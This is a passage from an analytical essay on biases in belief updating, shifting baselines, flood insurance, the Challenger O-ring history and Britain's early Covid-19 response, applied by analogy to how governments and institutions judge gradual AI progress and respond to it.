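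These patterns do not always hold. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) points out that the strength of evidence usually depends on several features. People who neglect one of them overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as in the card experiments. But neglecting several can make people too sensitive to another feature, so that they overreact to both weak and strong evidence. For instance, someone who ignores both how few tasks a benchmark contains and how many of them leaked into the training data might overreact to every gain in the score. It is therefore risky to predict an institution's error from the strength of the evidence alone.

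### Failing to combine evidence about a rare event

Even people who judge each piece of evidence correctly may not know how to combine the pieces. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, give the example of a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. The trait is present in 70% of those who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. The tests are independent, given whether the child has the trait. What is the probability that a child who tests positive on both has it?

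The answer is 98.3%. If s is the share of newborns with the trait, and a and b are the probabilities after a positive result on each test alone, then

odds after both = ((1 − s) / s) × (a / (1 − a)) × (b / (1 − b))

Here the odds that the child has the trait are 99 × 2.33 × 0.25, or about 58 to 1. Test B is strong evidence for the trait because it alone raised the probability from 1% to 20%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 25. The result is surprising because 20% sounds like a reason to doubt that the child has the trait.

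Piccione and Rubinstein asked students in New York and East Anglia versions of this question, describing the trait as very rare. Only 1% to 3% answered correctly. Many averaged the two figures, multiplied them or chose the higher one. Any correct answer must be higher than both figures, but only about a fifth of the students gave one that was. The students weren't paid for accuracy, but payment seems unlikely to have led many more of them to answer 98%.

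Something similar could happen with AI risk. Imagine that a government puts the probability of some dangerous capability at 1%, and that two teams with independent evidence each report 20%. The correct answer is then 86%, but a minister who averages the reports will say 20%. If both teams had relied on the same test, 20% would be right. Officials who know only the two percentages cannot tell these cases apart, so teams should also report their starting probability and what evidence they used.

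This result is consistent with the card experiments. Both tests are strong evidence by the standard of Augenblick and colleagues, since even the weaker one has a likelihood ratio far above 1.8. They look weak only because the trait is so rare that the probability of having it stays low even after a positive result.

### How people could make both errors

The overreaction to weak cards and the underreaction to gradual news in the stock market may both be real. A person could overreact to each small piece of evidence they notice and still underreact to the whole series, because they miss many of the pieces or never add them up. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested all of it.

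Augenblick and colleagues assume that people pay attention to the evidence, but acknowledge that they may ignore very weak information. Unlike their participants, who had to respond to every card, a busy official can ignore some AI models. Participants in an experiment by Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) acted as if they had missed 28% of the signals and misread 19% of those that contradicted their existing beliefs. In *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025) found that people underreact when nothing draws their attention to particular information, and more so in complex settings.

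Suppose the ministry overweights every piece of evidence it notices by as much as participants did in the first card experiment. If it notices all twelve pieces, it ends at 84%. If it misses two, the errors nearly cancel and it ends at 73%, close to the correct 72%. If it missed 28% of the pieces, the rate Aydogan and colleagues found, it would reach about 63%, so misses don't have to be very common to outweigh the overreaction. If it missed half, it would reach about 43%.

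Failing to add up the evidence causes a larger error. An official might start again from the original 10% every month and consider only the latest result. Each month's estimate would be 13.3%, a little above the correct 12.6% for one result. If the official averaged the twelve estimates at the end of the year, the answer would still be 13.3%, which is almost 60 points too low despite the overreaction to each result.

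Few people would be this forgetful, but some evidence supports a milder version. When Augenblick and colleagues showed participants several cards, they reacted less than they did to a single card with the same total strength. In the basketball experiment, by contrast, the screen showed fans their previous estimate, so they could easily start from it. An institution can do the same by writing down a probability and revising it after each result. Without such a record, staff who change jobs or judge each release by itself may keep starting again from an old figure.

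If this explanation is right, experts would overreact when asked about one release at a time, but their annual estimates would move too little. However, AI gets a lot of coverage, and officials who follow it closely may miss few releases. The overreaction found in the card experiments could then outweigh the effect of the releases they miss.

### Four kinds of evidence about AI

The table applies these theories to four kinds of evidence. The entries are inferences, since the experiments used cards, urns and basketball.

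| Evidence | Uncertain strength (Augenblick and colleagues) | System neglect (Massey and Wu) | Evidence missed or never added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark score | Overreaction, if the score is weak evidence | Overreaction, if the benchmark is noisy and progress is steady | Underreaction to a series of scores |
| New model release | Overreaction to a routine release, underreaction to a real jump | Underreaction, if tests are precise and the pace often changes | Underreaction, if people compare each model only with the last |
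| Viral demonstration | Overreaction | Overreaction, especially when progress is steady | No underreaction to the demonstration itself |
| Long-run trend line | Underreaction, if the trend is strong evidence | Underreaction, if the data are precise and the pace often changes | Little error among people who see the chart |

The theories' predictions differ most for AI model releases. A routine release that performs as expected is weak evidence, so Augenblick and colleagues' model predicts that people will overreact to it. But a release also comes with dozens of test results, and a reader who looks only at the headline will miss most of them and may update too little. Which error is larger probably depends on the reader. A specialist who studies every result may overreact to a release that a minister barely notices.

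A viral demonstration shows something impressive that an AI system did once, often after failures that nobody posted. It attracts attention but is usually weak evidence of what the system does reliably, so overreaction is the most likely error. Stories may make this worse. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) measured how strongly people reacted to evidence on a scale where 1 is correct and higher values mean overreaction. One type of participant averaged 3.28 when the evidence came in a story and 2.06 when it came from urns. The story made no difference for a second type, who seemed to follow a different updating rule. Both types overreacted in every condition, so the story can explain at most part of the overreaction.

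People who see a trend line don't have to combine years of results themselves, but they may still underreact to it. The slides *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) summarise research showing that forecasters are more likely to underreact when a series is persistent, meaning that changes last, and when they forecast the near future. They are more likely to overreact when changes are temporary or the forecast reaches further ahead. AI capability is very persistent, because developers rarely lose an ability once they have achieved it. Forecasters may therefore underreact to the trend when they predict the next year, but could overreact when they extend it by decades.

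### Do groups correct these errors?

Averaging people's estimates helps when they err in different directions. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) reports that most biases in individual updating cancelled out across participants, as when optimists balanced pessimists. Base-rate neglect, which means giving the starting probability too little weight, did not cancel out. The bias that Augenblick and colleagues describe does not cancel out either. If every member of a committee adjusts their estimate of a weak result's strength upwards, towards what is typical, the average will also be too high.

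A committee could do better by comparing its members' rough estimates before anyone makes this adjustment. The average of twenty independent estimates is much more reliable than any one of them, so it needs little adjustment.

Groups can also make underreaction worse, particularly when their members average opinions instead of combining evidence. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's models, every newcomer to a society gets a private signal about which of two claims is true, asks one other person's opinion, and averages the two. If each signal is wrong a third of the time, nobody's belief ever settles below one third or above two thirds, however many people join. Together, the members have more than enough evidence to be certain, but none of them becomes more confident than one signal would justify.

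Their other model concerns a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Each juror considers the case in which their own vote matters, which is when all the others have voted guilty. In a large jury, a Bayesian juror would treat that many guilty votes as nearly conclusive. A juror who averages instead takes the midpoint between the probability of guilt implied by those votes, which is close to 100%, and the probability implied by their own evidence. If conviction requires 90% confidence, such a juror votes guilty only when their own evidence implies at least 80%. In a large jury someone will nearly always fall short, so almost every defendant goes free. Jurors who take the higher of the two probabilities convict all the guilty, but also so many innocent people that the outcome is no better than never convicting anyone. Piccione and Rubinstein do not present either model as realistic. Still,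 an international body that needed every member's consent to act on AI could similarly fail to act if its members averaged.

In the experiments in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), many participants ignored how much reason other people had to be accurate, even when choosing between conflicting answers. This may lead them to give the best sources too little weight. A ministry would make the same mistake if it counted a careful evaluation and a casual opinion equally.

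There is much less evidence about whole organisations. Massey and Wu mention two companies that misjudged technological change. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving towards X-ray manufacturing and shifted considerable resources to it, but the industry never adopted it. A decade earlier the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, a mistake that lost it the lead in the American market and contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. Large organisations can evidently make both errors, but these two cases became known because they went wrong, so they don't show which error is more common.

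## What do slow hazards and disasters show about preparing in time?

The experiments with cards and urns took minutes, but institutions have to follow AI for years. Climate change and recurring floods are better comparisons in that respect. People live with them for decades, so researchers can check both what people notice and whether they prepare.

### A sense of normal that moves

If conditions change slowly enough, people may come to see the new conditions as normal without realising how much has changed. Researchers call this a shifting baseline. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how fast the baseline shifts for weather. The study counted how many of 2.18 billion Twitter posts, written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, mentioned the weather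 in each county and week. It also used each county's temperatures for the same week over the previous 15 years. Some places and seasons had warmed more than others, which made it possible to test whether people commented less on an unusual temperature if they had experienced it in recent years.

In cold conditions, a week 3°C colder than the 1981–1990 average drew extra comment at first, but after more than five years in a row of such cold, it no longer did. Unusual heat stopped drawing comment even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. The pattern suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

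People might also have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. To check this, Moore and colleagues used software to score the emotional tone of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made the tone more negative after five to ten years of exposure. People had come to see these temperatures as normal but were bothered by them as much as before.

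People who judge the present against the recent past can miss any amount of steady change. Suppose the climate warms by 0.5°C a decade and people compare each year with the weather four years earlier. Every year will seem 0.2°C warmer than normal, whether the total warming so far is one degree or four. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to a high-emissions projection for this century, temperatures stayed only slightly above what Americans would consider normal, and were below it in 26% of years.

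However, the number of posts measures what people find worth mentioning, which may differ from what they believe. Someone can stop remarking on warm winters and still accept what climate scientists say. Moore and colleagues did find that differences in belief in climate change between counties were related to recent temperatures, but they describe this as an initial result. They also studied only average temperatures, and storms or floods may be harder to get used to.

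A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 13-fold in two years, so anyone who compared today's AI models with those of two years ago could hardly miss the difference. For people to overlook this growth, their baseline would have to move much faster than it does for weather. This could happen if they compare each model only with the one they used a few months earlier, but the Twitter data cannot show whether they do.

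### Making a gradual change look sudden

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether a different kind of chart makes slow warming easier to notice. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters, where people skated on the lake. One group saw a chart of each winter's average temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The two sets of data had equally strong trends.

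Participants then rated the effect of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives average ratings of 7.5 for the lake chart and 6.6 for the temperature chart, and a similar gap when the researchers used real data from five lakes. In experiments with 799 people, the effect size (the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation) was d = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. At that size, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the temperature group had seen the temperatures.

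A follow-up with about 400 people suggested why. People who saw the lake chart were more likely to think the pattern had shifted noticeably at some point (73%, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature chart), and they agreed more about the year. But the change had been gradual, so the lake chart may correct one error while leading more people to see a turning point that didn't exist.

Liu and colleagues point out that they did not select the data to exaggerate the trend. That is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't show that the lake group was more accurate, since nobody knows the correct rating. Seeing a turning point that isn't there could also mislead people about the future. News that an AI model has passed a professional exam for the first time is similar to the lake chart. It may get a minister's attention, but a minister who takes it for a sudden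 leap may relax when there is no comparable news the following year.

### Flood insurance after a flood

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that many American homeowners buy flood insurance after a flood and later drop it. The study covers most of the United States from 1990 to 2007, when 643 floods were serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. Homeowners decide every year whether to insure, and the federal government, which sets the premiums, does not raise them for homes that have flooded, so changes in the number of policies should mainly reflect changes in how likely people think a flood is. One more flood should not change residents' estimate of the risk by much, because most communities have decades of flood records.

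In communities hit by a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose 8% that year and peaked the next year at 9% above its earlier level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. When another flood hit the same community, the rise and decline repeated.

A short memory can produce this pattern. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years. Someone who knows the whole record puts the yearly risk at 10%, and raises it to about 12% after a sixth flood. Someone who remembers only the last ten years, with one flood, also starts at 10% but overreacts to the new flood, raising their estimate to 18%. As the floods fade from memory, their estimate eventually falls below the true risk because they give too little weight to the full record.

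A community may forget past floods even if individuals don't, because people who know about them move away and newcomers never learn of them. The evidence is mixed. Insurance take-up fell back faster in growing communities, which fits this explanation. But if turnover were the cause, take-up should also jump more after floods in counties with many newcomers, and Gallagher found no larger jump there.

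Homeowners also reacted to floods they had only seen on television. In communities that escaped a flood but shared a local television market with the victims, the rise was about a third as large as in the flooded communities. It was no smaller when their flood history differed from the victims', which made the news less relevant to them.

Most homeowners pay premiums for flood insurance that are 30% to 40% above the damage they can expect, so going without it may be reasonable. It is harder to justify buying insurance after a flood and dropping it a few years later, because neither the risk nor the price has changed much.

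### Why voters' rewards matter

Homeowners who misjudge a flood risk bear the loss themselves, but elected officials spend other people's money and need votes, so they may fail to prepare even if they judge the risk perfectly. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each county had received in the three years before. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences, and adjusted for disaster damage, national trends and each county's previous vote.

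Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Only payments to individuals had this effect, not relief spent on things like clearing debris. Preparedness spending won no detectable support, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term.

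Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in the long run. The four-year estimate is uncertain, with a statistical margin of error from less than $2 to about $13. But from 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

Suppose a president accepts these estimates. A million dollars spent on flood defences will prevent perhaps $15 million of damage, much of it after the president has left office, and win no votes. The same million spent on relief will win about 37 votes. A president who wants to be re-elected has reason to favour relief, and a better flood forecast would not change that. Low spending on a danger, including AI, is therefore weak evidence that officials underestimate it.

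Voters may not be indifferent to preparedness. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the opposite. They also asked respondents about an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

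The two studies' results may differ because real voters seldom hear about prevention, whereas the survey told respondents about it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention. So a mistaken belief about voters, rather than about floods, may be partly to blame. If so, publicizing prevention projects would help more than improving estimates of the danger.

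### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Experts who monitor a danger closely can also get used to it. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traces the problem back more than eight years:

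- **1977:** A test shows that the joint opens slightly under pressure, when it should close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center call the design unacceptable, but the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, doubts that the movement matters much.
- **November 1980:** NASA classifies the second O-ring as a backup for the first. The same document admits that nobody knows whether it would seal the joint once pressure has built up.
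- **November 1981:** On the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burns into a primary O-ring. The designers had expected no gas to reach it at all. The top-level review before the next flight does not hear of the damage.
- **December 1982:** Managers at Marshall accept that the second ring is not a reliable backup and change the classification. The shuttle keeps flying.
- **January 1986:** Thiokol first advises against launching below 53°F (12°C). Its management then reverses this advice, although its engineers still object.

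The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this process the normalisation of deviance. After each sign of damage, engineers investigated, decided that the risk was acceptable, and let the shuttle fly. They then judged later damage against what they had already accepted, rather than against the original standard of no damage. Each decision made sense to them at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so they thought they had solved the problem. They attributed some incidents to freak circumstances unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed normal for the shuttle.

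Vaughan also blames NASA's organisation. Pressure to launch on schedule left no time to thoroughly study a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior managers reviewed every launch, but they depended on the project's own engineers for information, so the reviews tended to confirm what the project had already decided.

The engineers were right to find safe flights somewhat reassuring, but the flights were weak evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before the accident. That record is only about twice as likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 25. An AI company that has released two dozen models without serious harm has equally weak evidence that the next one is safe. The burned O-rings, by contrast, were direct evidence that NASA did not understand the joint.

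Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and its history, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that those who decided to launch did not know the problem's recent history and would probably have waited if they had known all the facts. If the Commission is right, poor communication explains the final decision better than a slow change in what people considered normal. Vaughan could answer that senior managers knew of the problem but received reports that made it look minor.

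According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission found that the joints were dangerous and that managers at both organisations either knew this or ought to have. Vaughan argues that most staff sincerely thought the shuttle was safe and followed the rules. Even if that is true, some may have set aside their doubts to keep to the schedule.

It is also hard to say how common the process is, because Vaughan started from a disaster and worked backwards. Many organisations probably accept small faults for years without an accident, and nobody investigates them. Vaughan points to a second case, the shuttle Columbia, which NASA lost in 2003 after years of accepting damage from falling foam. This was not an independent test, because Vaughan worked for the board that investigated Columbia, and the board compared its findings with Vaughan's earlier research on Challenger.

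### Preparations that came in time

Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flights to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But the evidence about the O-rings was ambiguous, so they looked less dangerous than they were.

Governments have sometimes acted early on slow hazards too. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. The American ban came without any visible disaster, though the ozone hole may have made the wider agreement easier.

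Voters have also agreed to pay for protection against future disasters. Gilens and colleagues found 11 proposals for disaster prevention that American state legislatures put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all proposals from legislatures over a similar period. With so few cases, the difference amounts to less than one proposal, but it gives no sign that prevention is unpopular. Texans approved $800 million to reduce flooding, and voters in New Jersey approved $400 million for dams and flood control. Some of these votes took place soon after a disaster, so not all of them show foresight.

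In most of these cases, people had to decide on a specific measure with a known purpose, and usually a known price, rather than on how worried to be. The measures also lasted. A dam keeps working after residents have forgotten the last flood, while an insurance policy lapses if its owner stops paying. Gallagher suggests selling insurance policies that last several years or renew automatically, so that homeowners who buy one while they remember a flood keep it after the memory fades.

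This is harder to do for AI. Flood risk changes so little that American communities have rarely revised flood maps drawn in the 1970s and early 1980s, so a dam built for that risk stays useful for decades. But a safeguard designed for this year's models may be inadequate for next year's. It would last as long as a dam only if its requirements became stricter as capability grew, without a new vote each time.

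## What does the response to pandemics show?

An epidemic can grow several times larger while a government decides what to do about it. In that respect it is more like AI than flood risk is, since flood risk changes little from one decade to the next. Britain's response to Covid-19 in early 2020 is a particularly useful case because a public inquiry has since worked out much of what ministers and scientists knew, and when.

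### From warning to lockdown in Britain

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its second report, *Module 2 Report*, in November 2025. In it, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late".

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis, first met about the virus on 22 January. The BBC journalists Pym and Nathoo report the Inquiry's view that by the end of January the threat should have been clear and urgent planning should have started. All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. Hallett called February "a lost month". The Cabinet did not meet during the February school holiday, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired no meetings that month of COBR, the government's emergency committee, according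 to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

Poor information was partly to blame. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* explains that Britain had too little testing to show how far the virus had spread, and that the health department gave misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

On 13 March, new data showed that the epidemic was much larger and spreading much faster than SAGE had thought. The blog julesandjames (2023) quotes evidence to the Inquiry that SAGE had not advised stronger measures on 10 March because it did not know how widely the virus had spread or "how short the doubling time had become". On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and to isolate if anyone in their household had symptoms. Johnson announced a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

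### An emergency that came too slowly for emergency law

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations if the need is urgent. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, reports that officials considered using it before a COBR meeting on 2 March. A briefing for Johnson said the Act was meant for "no-notice crises", whereas a pandemic was "a rising tide event". Officials expected about eight weeks before the peak, so COBR decided there was time to pass a new law. Another note warned that using the Act for the first time might look like "an overreaction or failure to prepare".

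This decision probably didn't delay the lockdown. The new act became law on 25 March, two days after Johnson's announcement, and contained no specific lockdown power. The government relied instead on a public health act from 1984. But the episode is a clear case of an institution treating a gradual danger differently from a sudden one. While there was still time to prepare, the danger did not clearly meet the legal standard of urgency.

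### The cost of one week

Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. She found that this would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July, by 48%, or about 23,000, based on a 2021 model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. On that estimate, the week's delay almost doubled the number of deaths.

*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026), by the head of the regulator of official statistics, does not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about timing but objects to how the Inquiry presented the modelling. The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction, which made the result sound far more certain than it was. The summary also attributed the 23,000 to an earlier lockdown alone, but Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved the voluntary measures a week earlier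 as well.

In the model's alternative history, the voluntary measures begin on 9 March, four days before SAGE learned how fast the virus was spreading. If ministers had acted on the new data the day it arrived, they would have prevented only some of the 23,000 deaths, because the data came too late to prevent the rest.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive, but that Hallett had based the conclusion about timing on all the evidence, not just the model.

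Other critics reject the estimate altogether. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson believe the Inquiry presented speculation as fact. An article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average, and argues that one extra week of lockdown could not have halved them. But these figures measure different things. The 3% is an average over many lockdowns, including late ones, whereas Ferguson's model estimated the effect of introducing a whole set of measures earlier, when far fewer people were infected.

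The critics have a better argument about behaviour. Many people began staying at home before the law required it, but epidemic models usually assume that behaviour changes only when the government intervenes. If people would have become more careful anyway, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives than the model implies. It might also have postponed some deaths rather than prevented them. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out that the Inquiry did not suggest that Britain's toll for the whole pandemic, 227,000, would have been lower. It seems safe to conclude that the delay caused many deaths in the first wave, but estimates of the number depend heavily on the model.

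### Where the delay came from

Fifty-two days passed between the end of January and 23 March. For the first 42, SAGE did not know how fast the epidemic was growing. The government then took three days to introduce voluntary measures and another seven to order a lockdown. By this count, recognition took about four fifths of the delay and decision took most of the rest. Implementation took almost no time, because people could stay at home as soon as Johnson told them to.

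But recognition depended on earlier decisions as well as on what ministers believed. Ministers already knew the worst case in February, and they could have expanded testing and planned for a lockdown without knowing the doubling time. Testing capacity takes months to build, so they lacked information in March because nobody had decided to expand it in January or February.

Uncertainty about what ministers would accept also left them with little analysis of lockdown, the option they eventually chose. John Edmunds, one of the government's epidemic modellers, told the Inquiry that the modellers were slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Pym and Nathoo report that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containing the virus. The Inquiry thought this was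 the wrong approach because containment had failed by 12 March.

Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, accuses the Inquiry of rewriting history and says that the experts "advised us to do almost nothing". This is partly true, since Hallett found that government scientists at first advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak, partly to build up immunity in the population. Ministers were therefore following the advice they received for part of this period.

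Poor information is a much less plausible explanation for the delay that autumn. By then Britain had better data and far more testing, and scientists had predicted a second wave since early in the pandemic. Hallett found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made England's second lockdown, on 5 November, shorter or even unnecessary. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. The autumn delay therefore came mostly from slow decisions, whereas the first delay came largely from slow recognition of the threat.

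### Did people misunderstand exponential growth?

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary on 22 July 2020 that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Psychologists call this common difficulty exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, 3,200 will be infected after 15 days. Someone who sees 100 new infections in the first three days and expects 100 more every three days will predict 600.

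Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975) that people underestimate exponential growth. They gave participants a growing series, as numbers or a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often two thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. Wagenaar and Han Timmers later found that people extrapolated no better when they saw more data points. This is evidence against the hope that frequent small steps in AI will correct people's expectations by themselves.

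Covid-19 let researchers study whether the bias affects what people want governments to do. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the United States in late March 2020. In the first, participants perceived the growth in cases as roughly linear, and conservatives did so more than liberals. In the other two, the researchers instructed some participants to avoid this error. Those participants gave higher estimates of growth and, as a result, were more in favour of social distancing. Since the researchers decided who received the instruction, this is good evidence that the bias lowers support for social distancing. However, people who support social distancing in a questionnaire may not stay at home.

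In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021) gave online participants from many countries several weeks of real case numbers and asked them to predict later weeks. The predicted curves were much flatter than the real ones. Participants with a stronger bias toward underestimating growth also reported following fewer of the World Health Organization's safety recommendations and had more faith in their government's actions. Showing the earlier cases as plain numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias. The link with compliance is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who are careless about numbers are also careless about hygiene.

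In a survey in four countries, people who understood exponential growth were no more likely to keep their distance from others, but people who worried about the virus were. People can fear a disease without being able to predict how fast it will spread. The survey is consistent with the American experiments, because correcting an error can change someone's opinion of a policy without changing their habits.

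The bias explains little of Britain's delay. SAGE's modellers understood exponential growth, but at first lacked the data to see how fast the epidemic was growing. In the autumn they had the data, and ministers still waited. A better grasp of exponential growth might have helped Johnson understand the warnings, but it wouldn't have made a second lockdown less unpopular.

### Early responses and a false alarm

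Some governments moved early. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak started. An outbreak of SARS had killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the government had set up a permanent command centre for epidemics the next year. After a serious outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could quickly approve new tests in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had a handful of confirmed cases, officials asked companies to develop a Covid test, and they approved the first one about a week later.

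American homeowners forget a flood within nine years, but Taiwan still responded quickly to COVID-19, 17 years after SARS. This was probably because it had an organisation whose job was to watch for the next epidemic, so it didn't have to rely on people's memories. Experience alone does not guarantee a quick response. SARS also killed more than 40 people in and around Toronto, yet Canada didn't close down until mid-March 2020, at about the same time as countries that had escaped SARS.

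The memory of an earlier disaster can also cause an overreaction. In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The virus did not spread beyond the base, but vaccination still began in October. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by mid-December, when the government stopped the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

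The lack of a pandemic doesn't prove that Ford was wrong in March. Ordering a vaccine can be sensible even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that people will need it. The clearer mistake was that officials hardly changed their plans later, as each month without a new outbreak added evidence that the danger had passed. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) criticised the government for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as it decided to produce it. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and started vaccinating people only if the virus reappeared.

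The Covid Inquiry drew the opposite lesson from 2020. Its executive summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), advises governments facing possible exponential growth to act earlier and "harder" than seems ideal, because putting off a decision amounts to deciding not to intervene. This is good advice for a virus that is already spreading, but a government that followed it after every alarm would sometimes overreact, as in 1976. Storing vaccine or expanding testing is much easier to justify on weak evidence than vaccinating a whole population or closing schools.

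### The argument from Covid to AI

In May 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used the early pandemic to question whether gradual progress towards very powerful AI would be safer than a sudden jump, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Many people expected it to be safer because institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that most governments had the same advantages with Covid-19 and failed to use them. They had experience of SARS, but its lessons did not fully carry over because people without symptoms could spread Covid-19. Western countries had at least a month of warning from China, yet most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or tests. As late as March, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who acted in time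 had to do so before there was a consensus, and risked appearing to overreact.

Replies in the same thread objected that gradual AI progress would give institutions years to respond, not weeks. On this view, the pandemic more closely resembles a fast change in AI, so its first months are poor evidence about how institutions deal with slow changes.

The objection is right about calendar time, but growth during the delay also matters. In mid-March 2020, infections in Britain were doubling about every three to four days, so the ten days between SAGE's discovery and the lockdown were enough for roughly three doublings at that pace. METR's time horizon takes about nine months to double three times at the rate since 2024, and about 19 months at the average rate from 2019 to 2025. Legislatures often need that long to pass and apply a law. A government could therefore take roughly 27 to 59 times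 as long to respond to AI as Britain took to lock down after SAGE's discovery, and fall behind by about the same number of doublings.

Pandemics are also an imperfect guide to AI. When infections double, deaths roughly double a few weeks later, but nobody knows how much more harm an AI system can do when its time horizon doubles. Responding three doublings late could therefore be disastrous or make little difference.

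Krakovna wrote during the first wave, and governments' later record is more mixed. In December 2020 Britain became the first country to start vaccinating, less than a year after the virus appeared. The four governments also ended the 2021 lockdown more carefully than the first, delaying steps so that more people could be vaccinated. But they had no detailed plans for a variant that could escape the vaccines, even though their advisers had repeatedly named this as the biggest strategic risk. Hallett found that if the Omicron variant had been as severe as earlier ones, the consequences would have been disastrous. Governments evidently learned more from problems they had experienced than from ones their advisers foresaw. This partly supports Krakovna's worry about applying lessons from weaker AI systems to stronger ones.

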